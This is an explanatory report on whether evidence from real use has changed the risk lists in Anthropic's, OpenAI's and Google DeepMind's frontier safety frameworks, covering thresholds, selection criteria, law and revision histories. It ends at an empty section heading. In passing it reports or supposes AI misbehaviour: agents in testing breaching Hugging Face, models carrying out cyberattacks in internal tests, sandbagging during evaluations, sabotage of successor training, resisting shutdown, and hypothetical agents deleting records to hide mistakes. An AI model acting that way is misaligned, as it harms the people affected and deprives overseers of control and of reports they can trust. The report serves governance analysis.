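# Has evidence from real usage ever changed which risks frontier AI safety frameworks track?

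## What do frontier safety frameworks track, and what counts as usage evidence?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe harms its strongest models could cause, sets the level of ability at which each harm becomes a real prospect, and specifies the protections a model at that level needs. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes its policy as the voluntary framework it uses to mitigate catastrophic risks. These policies are voluntary in that developers wrote them for themselves and can rewrite them when they like.

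Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came first, with version 1.0 taking effect on 19 September 2023, according to Anthropic's (2026) version list. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and did not change it until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the earliest date on its own version list. By July 2026, Anthropic was on its ninth version, DeepMind on its fourth and OpenAI on its second. The companies had therefore made twelve revisions in which evidence from real usage could have changed the risks they track.

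### From a risk to a threshold

The cybersecurity entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts fit together. It begins with a threat model, which describes who could cause severe harm with a model, by what steps, and how the model would help. OpenAI's concern is that a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, making familiar kinds of cyberattack automatic and far more numerous.

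OpenAI uses the threat model to set thresholds, the levels of capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. In general, a "High" model widens an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" model opens a new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can run whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets by itself, or if it can automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, given tools and no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

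OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

To check whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores count as warning signs. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as expert testing or laboratory trials. A second report covers the safeguards. The panel then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with or without the panel's agreement. This process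 is a gate, meaning a point where someone can delay or block a release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Three weeks later, after more tests, it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra*, its first at the Critical level.

The other two companies use different vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. "Tracked" therefore refers to the less severe tier at DeepMind, whereas OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are the risks it watches most closely. The plain meaning is better for comparing companies, so a tracked risk here is one that a framework names and ties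 to a danger level, to testing or to required safeguards.

Anthropic's thresholds have restricted development and release less since the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It does commit to delaying development or release if it clearly leads with a model able to automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

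### What the three companies track now

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all set a high bar for the risks their frameworks track, but only OpenAI quantifies it. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. Anthropic refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and says it uses these words in their ordinary sense, not a statutory one. DeepMind refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a figure. A developer can therefore see a harm in its usage data every day and still be consistent in leaving it off the list as too small. All three companies handle lesser harms through other policies.

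The table compares RSP 3.4 (8 July 2026), Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) and Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026), the latest versions found as of early October 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Tracked, at two levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not listed | Research Category only | Tracked, together with chemical and biological |
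| Cyberattack | Not listed | Tracked | Tracked |
| Automation of AI research | Tracked, as part of automated research in key fields | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" | Tracked, at two levels |
| Misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) | Tracked, for high-stakes settings | Four related Research Categories, such as evading safeguards | Tracked, at the lower level |
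| Manipulation or persuasion | Not listed | Handled outside the framework | Tracked, marked "exploratory" |

The three lists overlap less than one might expect, given that the companies build similar products and read each other's policies. All three developers fully track only two of the risks in the table. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and DeepMind both do. OpenAI and DeepMind take opposite positions on manipulation.

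OpenAI's Research Categories cover abilities that do not meet its five criteria for full tracking but that it thinks are worth studying. Most have no threshold of their own, but they still have some effect. For instance, if OpenAI finds that a model can hide its abilities during tests ("sandbagging"), it should change the tests or assume the worst plausible score. Moving an ability between full tracking and the Research Categories is therefore a real change of status, and it belongs among the changes to examine.

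OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because agents it was testing had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and because Astra was approaching the Critical level. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with California's and the European Union's rules, but it says there that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise keeps its legal compliance documents apart from the RSP. A new law might therefore lead a company to write a new document without changing its original list of risks.

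### Four kinds of evidence

Developers learn about the dangers of their models from several kinds of evidence, which company statements often group under a word like "experience". Four kinds need to be distinguished.

A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour before customers get it. OpenAI's August tests of Astra are an example.

In an expert threat model, experts reason about how a harm could happen, whether or not anyone has tried to cause it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reasoned that its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involved many people using a model without safeguards, more likely through a universal jailbreak (one technique that defeats the safeguards generally) than through theft of the model. It therefore narrowed the range of thieves its security standard had to stop.

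An operational incident is a harmful event during a developer's own training, testing or internal use of a model. For example, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Usage evidence is what a developer learns from how people use a released model, for example that customers are using a chatbot to run a covert influence operation.

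Developers gather usage evidence in three main ways. They can run software that groups and summarises conversations so that staff see patterns without reading individual chats. They also investigate accounts flagged by automated monitors or outside tips, and they collect reports from users. OpenAI's framework describes monitoring in which auxiliary models look for harmful requests and jailbreak attempts and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers.

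Usage evidence and operational incidents both involve real model behavior, but they can reach a company at different stages. An incident in the company's own test can come to light before any customer has the model, early enough to stop a release. Usage evidence, by definition, starts after some release, even if only to a small vetted group. It can shape the next model's safeguards or the next version of the framework, but it comes late for the model that produced it.

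Some evidence falls between the two. Google DeepMind allows itself to judge whether a model has reached the thresholds for automating AI research partly by how much its own research has sped up. This evidence comes from real work with a model, but Google staff do that work, so it is closer to internal measurement than to evidence from customers. Paid attempts to break a model's safeguards are also hard to classify. Anthropic lists expert red-teaming and bug bounties alongside threat intelligence, but only threat intelligence draws on what actual attackers do.

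A threshold that refers to use is different from usage evidence. One column of Anthropic's table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the table's entry on misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Whether the entry applies therefore depends partly on how people deploy a model, but that doesn't show that anything Anthropic saw in deployment persuaded it to write the entry.

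### What counts as a change

A developer that gets bad news about its models has several ways to respond, and most of them leave the list of risks alone.

Evidence can change how a company rates a risk without changing which risks its framework tracks. Astra's designation as Critical was a large step for OpenAI, but the company already tracked cybersecurity and did not change the threshold. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media, summarising another outlet's story, says that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

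A framework revision can change a safeguard. The April 2026 version of DeepMind's framework raised its recommended security level for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, to better protect them from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals.

A company can also change its usage policy, the rules that customers must follow. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes Anthropic's first revision of those rules in more than a year, which will forbid sustained and needless cruelty towards its models from 12 November 2026. That rule does not affect which catastrophic risks the company tests for.

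This report examines whether usage evidence has led a developer to add a risk to its list, drop one, or change what a listed risk means. Additions and removals are fairly easy to spot. In April 2025 OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. Five months later Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that DeepMind was expanding its risk domains.

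Redefinitions take closer reading because a threshold's meaning can change while its title stays the same. Anthropic's entry on automated research is the clearest example. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI makes two years' progress in one for reasons that probably relate to automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI systems by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

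In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress merely held steady because other sources of growth were drying up. It reasoned that the trend might well just continue. This changed the definition of a risk, and Anthropic says the change came out of discussion.

The RSP also may not list every risk Anthropic tracks. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must state which threat models it covers and how Anthropic chose them. The risks in the RSP are a minimum, so Anthropic could begin assessing a new danger in a Risk Report without changing the policy. Anyone who compared only versions of the RSP would miss it.

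It is easier to show that a framework changed than to show why. A revision that follows a wave of misuse may have a different cause, such as laboratory results, advice from outside experts, an accident at the company or a new legal duty. The best evidence would be a developer's statement that it made the change because of what it learned from users. Without such a statement, the change would have to concern the same risk as the usage evidence, and the other explanations would have to fit the dates and wording less well.

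## Do the rules for choosing risks leave room for usage evidence?

None of the three companies forbids using evidence from real usage to choose which risks to track. But when they describe how they make that choice, they mostly name research and expert judgement as their sources. Usage evidence tends to come in later, when staff judge how serious an already listed risk has become.

### OpenAI's five criteria

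Of the three companies, only OpenAI publishes a test for deciding which risks its framework tracks. It starts with what OpenAI calls a holistic risk assessment, based on its "own internal research and signals". Where it sees fit, the company adds advice from academics, domain experts, industry bodies and the US government, and takes account of legal mandates. OpenAI doesn't define "signals", which could include reports from the staff who investigate misuse or mean little more than test results.

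If the assessment turns up a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may track the capability fully, provided the risk meets five criteria, which it adapted in part from Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
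4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

Investment scams that begin with a fake romance are a useful test case because the harm is known to occur. OpenAI has reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for such scams.

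Scams can meet the first and third criteria, but only if we project their future harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the damage to come from one event, so many small losses could in principle add up. If the average victim lost $20,000, it would take ten million victims to reach $200 billion. Models could conceivably make that possible by keeping up thousands of intimate conversations at once in any language. But investigators see only particular gangs and accounts, so harm on that scale is a forecast.

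The risk from scams is harder to measure. A test could show how convincing a model's messages are, and perhaps how long a volunteer keeps talking to it. It wouldn't show how many accounts a gang can open or whether a bank stops the transfer, and those largely determine the size of the loss. Scams would probably fail a strict reading of the second criterion.

Romance scams are much older than chatbots, but they could still meet the fourth criterion because OpenAI's wording covers scale, actor and cost as well as the outcome. If five people with a model can now run an operation that used to need a compound full of staff, that might count as net new. Usage logs would be excellent evidence of this, because they could show how many conversations each account holder runs and in which languages.

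Scams fail most clearly on the fifth criterion. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the hundreds of billions in losses that would make the harm severe would build up over months or years. In that time banks could change their rules, police could make arrests and OpenAI could close accounts.

Much of what a company learns from its users would fail in the same place. Monitoring is good at finding harms that recur and grow in plain view, and the fifth criterion tends to exclude them because their slow growth leaves time to respond. (Persuasion, which OpenAI took off its list in 2025, may have failed here too, though the company didn't name a criterion.)

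In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment experience an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. An engineered pandemic would meet all five criteria even if usage logs contained no evidence of one.

OpenAI's rules leave some room for usage evidence. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and can update its Tracked Categories whenever it learns "significant new information" from any source. It also reviews its Research Categories periodically and sends the findings to the Safety Advisory Group. One of these categories, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model that can survive on its own, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI's listed response is to convert it to a Tracked Category. If monitors found a customer's agent renting its own servers and copying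 itself to new ones, that would be usage evidence for the conversion. One agent paying for its own servers wouldn't be enough, however, because the definition requires the agent's illegal activities to add up to severe harm.

The company decides on changes to the list internally, through the same process it uses for release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by company leadership for one-year terms, advises the chief executive or a designee, who then decides. The board can reverse the decision. The staff who investigate misuse have no formal role in this process, so their findings affect the list only if someone who does have a role takes them up.

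OpenAI may drop the criteria as it rewrites the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Looser tests at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's staff choose risks without a checklist. They start with a wide range of risks the company's models could pose and work out which could cause significant or severe harm. For each domain that remains, they write specific scenarios, then set the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to bring a scenario about.

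For the first step, DeepMind says it draws on the characteristics of its models, internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include post-market monitoring, the company's term for watching a model after release. DeepMind says it chose its current domains based on "early research".

Monitoring appears in the next step, when staff compare a model with the existing thresholds. DeepMind tries to learn from its monitoring there, including from its handling of incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". The learning it describes doesn't include incidents outside those domains, although other Google safety teams may pick them up.

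DeepMind can still change its list of risk domains at the yearly review, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Reviewers consider factors such as research, evaluation results, information shared between companies and how well DeepMind has followed the framework. These examples again leave out usage evidence. A wave of serious harm in an unlisted area would surely be grounds for an early review, but someone would have to make that argument.

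Scams are more likely to qualify under DeepMind's system than under OpenAI's. OpenAI treats slowness as a reason not to list a risk, but DeepMind has no rule that a harm must be sudden. Its manipulation threshold covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in extra harm at severe scale. A decision about one's life savings might be such a context. DeepMind considers speed later, when deciding how much to spend on securing the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. It sees less need for expensive protection against manipulation because the harm is slow and society can defend itself.

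Anthropic decides which risks to track almost entirely by judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines catastrophic risk in words and sets no further criteria. Scams don't meet that definition, because even enormous losses to fraud would hardly threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. Anthropic would instead deal with scams under its usage policy.

Usage evidence can fairly easily be included in the Risk Reports, which can cover dangers that the policy doesn't list. Each report covers every publicly released model, and staff can weigh evidence other than evaluations where appropriate. If a team found a new catastrophic danger in Claude's traffic in March, it could therefore appear in that summer's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,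 an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the same risk anyway.

Nothing requires Anthropic to look at usage when it chooses threat models. The policy mentions threat intelligence as a way to keep assessing whether jailbreaks could defeat Anthropic's protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Outside reviewers could object that a report has missed a danger, but Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that meets the automated research threshold.

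Changing the policy's own list takes more steps, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose the change and the board must approve it after consulting the trust. In March 2025 Anthropic also committed to reconsider every capability threshold whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The policy that replaced that version in 2026 doesn't include this commitment, so Anthropic no longer has a set occasion to review the whole list.

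### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote a second list of risks because of legislation. The list is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in May 2026, and covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework has separate clauses on identifying and analysing risks, and they list different evidence.

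OpenAI repeats the phrase "internal research and signals" when describing how it identifies risks, and adds the European Commission to the bodies it may consult. To analyze risks, it lists "insights from other deployed models", "post-release monitoring" and investigations of serious incidents, alongside evaluations, literature reviews and expert advice.

Usage evidence has a stated role in measuring listed risks and, at best, an implied role in discovering others. Suppose monitors notice that customers' agents often delete records to hide their own mistakes. That behaviour plausibly belongs under loss of control, so OpenAI's analysts can use it to estimate how probable and how severe the risk is, and it might help move a model into a higher risk tier. Now suppose they notice that one popular model keeps giving people the same wrong dose of a common medicine. This fits none of the four categories,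 so someone would first have to identify a new risk, and the only term in the rules that could cover the evidence is the vague word "signals".

OpenAI says it may assess risks throughout a model's life, including after release, and its yearly review of its framework can take account of "other incidents affecting the industry". But its legal department chooses the factors for that review and oversees updates. OpenAI can learn of incidents from automated monitoring, user complaints, employees, regulators and the press, and may hold a retrospective afterwards to record the lessons. It doesn't describe a step for using those lessons to revise the list of risks.

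OpenAI lists manipulation in this document but sets no danger tiers for it, explaining that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. It is the only listed risk for which OpenAI relies mainly on usage evidence.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to address the same four risks. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. When compiling that list, they must consider information from post-market monitoring, as well as serious incidents and near misses, for the model and similar ones.

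The Code therefore gives usage evidence a role in identifying risks, a step where OpenAI doesn't mention it. The two may be closer in practice, since OpenAI presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, and the full version could follow the Code more closely. The AI Act also defines harm more broadly than the companies do. Its definition of systemic risk is based partly on "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, with no minimum number of deaths. Scams or wrong doses of medicine would be more likely to qualify under the Act than under OpenAI's criteria, although the risk must still be specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely.

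Signatories must also monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and running channels for reporting problems. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They are supposed to use the information from all of this to identify risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce the risk, and what would make them update the framework. But the legislature itself defined which risks count as catastrophic. A risk counts if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level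 help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Those figures are far below OpenAI's own bar, yet scams fail here as well. Ten million separate frauds are not a single incident.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law ties those incidents to dangers it already names, so officials will learn more about those dangers from the reports, but the reporting process gives no one a way to add new ones to the list.

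SB 53 could still help outsiders learn why a developer changed its list of risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI repeats that commitment in its compliance document, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic promises to record how each version of its policy differs from the last, but that record need not include the reasons for the changes.

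### Should a list of rare catastrophes respond to use?

One might think that a company with billions of harmless conversations behind it has learned that catastrophe is very unlikely. The arithmetic is less comforting. Suppose people use a model n times without a catastrophe, and each use carries the same small, independent chance p of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably open, set that probability to 5 per cent:

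(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million uses without a catastrophe, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in a million.

But a rate of three in a million would still cause an average of three catastrophes in the next million uses. More generally, a clean record over n uses can't rule out a rate that would cause about three catastrophes in the next n. That rate might be tolerable for faults in a toaster, but not for catastrophes.

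Choosing n is a bigger problem. Out of a billion conversations, perhaps a hundred involve a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. The other conversations, about things like recipes and homework, provide almost no evidence of what those hundred people could achieve. If all hundred failed, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the chance that an attempt succeeds, far above the three in a billion that results from counting every conversation. Even that limit assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, which stops being true when models get stronger or attackers learn from earlier failures.

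So a clean usage record is a weak reason to take a catastrophe off a list. Usage evidence is a much stronger reason to add one, because it then consists of things that happened. If ten of the hundred would-be attackers had got real help with a difficult step, investigators would have learned a great deal without waiting for an attack. This is why it matters that the EU Code includes near misses.

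Researchers disagree about how far policy should go beyond evidence of this kind. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write about governments, but their argument applies to companies too. They consider evidence indispensable but object to a standard of proof so high that policymakers neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The concern is greater for a risk list that changes only in response to usage evidence, because the developer holds nearly all the usage data and would be judging whether its own records showed a problem.

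In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however well models perform in tests. If they are right, people will usually have time to notice harms and adapt. They are sceptical of drastic policies based on speculative catastrophes and prioritise resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would also place many defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing messages. On this view, a list of risks built from expert scenarios could direct effort to the wrong places, and evidence of how people use released models should count for a lot.

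Resilience suits harms that arrive gradually, so it suits pandemics poorly. Developers can also learn something important before public release, as OpenAI did when it concluded from evaluations that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattack. But relying on foresight has a problem too, because experts can always imagine another disaster, and a developer that tracked them all would have little time to test for any of them properly. OpenAI's criteria are partly a way to keep the list short.

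The two papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues want regulators to begin by making it easier to identify and study AI risks, while Narayanan and Kapoor want better monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. They disagree about what to do before that evidence is available, and the answer depends on whether a given danger shows up on a small scale first. Scams and most cyberattacks do, but lone attempts to make a pathogen mostly don't, because a failed attempt may look like a student asking odd questions.

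This suggests that a company could list pathogens on foresight alone but revise its entries on cyberattack or manipulation based on what investigators find. DeepMind's new lower tier, for harm that is significant but not severe, looks well suited to entries that change with evidence. But the company has set lower-tier thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misaligned AI. It has none for cyberattack and manipulation, which probably leave far more traces in ordinary use, though it says it may add others as its "threat modeling develops".

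## What reasons have developers given for revising their lists of risks?

Developers usually give a reason when they revise a framework. In the notes published with revisions so far, no developer has cited a finding about its customers as the reason for changing its list of risks. Developers mostly credit threat modelling, expert advice and difficulty applying their own rules. Some of these explanations are specific enough to check, but others are so vague that they could cover evidence from usage.

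### A three-part test

It is fair to say that usage evidence changed a framework if three things are true:

1. The evidence came first, so the developer had it when it decided on the change.
2. The developer cites the evidence as a reason for the change, or other documents show that its staff relied on it.
3. No rival cause explains the change as well.

Suppose criminals use a company's voice model to pose as grid engineers and persuade power station staff to shut down their plants. In June the company adds impersonation attacks on infrastructure to its list of risks and cites the case. If no law or competitor's framework covers the subject, the change counts as one prompted by evidence from real usage. It doesn't count if a law taking effect in July requires the same entry, because the company would have had to add it anyway.

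When a developer adds a risk after seeing evidence of it in real usage, the timing alone does little to show that the evidence prompted the change. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has probably seen some small version of any harm it might add, so nearly every new entry will come after some usage evidence.

Five causes other than evidence from real usage come up repeatedly. Pre-release evaluations may reveal an alarming capability or stop giving clear results. Threat modelling may convince experts that a different kind of attacker matters. A new law may require an entry, and the entry's wording and date will then tend to match the statute. A developer may copy its competitors, as OpenAI openly did when it adapted its criteria from Meta's framework. Staff may also find a threshold so awkward to apply that they rewrite it. For 2026, accidents in a developer's own testing are a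 sixth cause, which Constantin reported as a reason for OpenAI's planned rewrite.

The table applies the test to every version the three companies have published, with the first versions as starting points. The Anthropic entries come mostly from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Version | Change to the list or definitions | Stated reason | Verdict |
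|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, Sept 2023 | First list | None needed | Starting point |
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 2024 | Added AI research; reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" | New view of which abilities call for stronger safeguards | Fails: threat modelling explains it |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for state programmes; split AI research in two | To clarify what lies beyond existing safeguards | Fails: threat modelling and ease of operation explain it |
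| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | None | Narrower security standard, based on threat models | No change to test |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 2026 | Dropped nuclear and radiological weapons; gave misaligned AI its own entry; widened automated research | Ambiguous thresholds, political climate, safeguards too hard for one company | Fails: no usage evidence cited |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified automated research | Readers' comments and further discussion | Fails: ease of operation explains it |
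| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | None | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No change to test |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined novel chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat model better | Fails: threat modelling explains it |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined automated research | Problems that came up in discussion | Fails: ease of operation explains it |
| OpenAI beta, Dec 2023 | First list | None needed | Starting point |
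| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Moved persuasion out; moved nuclear risks and most of autonomy to Research Categories | New criteria, testing, expert advice, "lessons from the field" | Unproven: no finding named |
| DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | First list | None needed | Starting point |
| DeepMind 2.0, Feb 2025 | Added deceptive alignment; dropped autonomy as a separate domain | Work with outside experts and use of the framework on Gemini 2.0 | Fails: threat modelling and testing explain it |
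| DeepMind 3.0, Sept 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; expanded misalignment | Research and experience with earlier versions | Fails: no usage finding cited |
| DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Added a lower tier; merged misalignment with AI research | No announcement | Fails: no usage evidence cited |

Ten of the twelve revisions changed the list or a definition. OpenAI's is the only one whose stated reasons leave a real possibility that evidence from usage contributed.

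### Anthropic's early lessons were about its own tests

When Anthropic first revised its policy in October 2024, it published a review under the heading "Learning from Experience". The review covered how well Anthropic had followed its own policy, rather than evidence from real usage. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. They had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy's text, which one reading of the policy required. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

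Anthropic explained its two changes to the list by reasoning about threats. It had originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the dangers were. By October 2024 it no longer thought this ability justified those safeguards at the level it had set, so reaching that level would prompt only more testing and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development, because they could speed up progress beyond its ability to assess new dangers.

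In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for those that could dramatically accelerate progress. The two levels involve different dangers. Two months later Anthropic explained that its main worry at the entry level was a model sabotaging the company from within, which could happen even if research wasn't moving any faster.

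Anthropic said it added the new threshold to clarify which abilities would need more than its ASL-3 safeguards, a strict set of protections that it had designed but not yet activated. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It had earlier committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it built a model at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March as too complicated, but it still needed some idea of what came after ASL-3. State-backed users asking Claude about weapons could conceivably have prompted the new threshold too, but Anthropic mentions no such users.

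### The rewrite of February 2026

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with the split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and no company could easily meet on its own the requirements for the most capable models.

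Anthropic's main example of ambiguous evidence about risk was biology. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the study ended. Slow evidence is therefore a problem for laboratory studies as well as for learning from customer use.

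Anthropic had run into similar trouble with AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

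These reasons explain why Anthropic restructured its commitments. They do much less to explain the changes to its list, which were considerable. The old thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. The later changelog entries don't mention this change, so it must date from the rewrite. OpenAI had stopped fully tracking nuclear risks ten months earlier. Anthropic may have followed its competitor or reached the same view independently, but its announcement doesn't discuss the subject. (Its position on cyberattack needs separate treatment, because it has published a good deal about attackers who used Claude.)

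Anthropic also gave misaligned AI its own entry. Previously, a model had to cross the entry-level research threshold before Anthropic was required to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new entry instead covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company still considered catastrophe from its customers' use of a misaligned model unlikely compared with catastrophe from internal use. Evidence for this entry would therefore come mostly from Anthropic's own staff and systems, though one might expect this change, more than any other in the rewrite, to come from watching models at work.

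Anthropic came closest to citing usage when it described how much its products had changed. It wrote that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and act over many steps, and that each new ability has brought new risks. Customers may well have helped Anthropic discover some of those risks. But the company doesn't describe a case or link one to an entry on its list, and it could have predicted most of the risks from the abilities alone.

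### Three redefinitions in 2026

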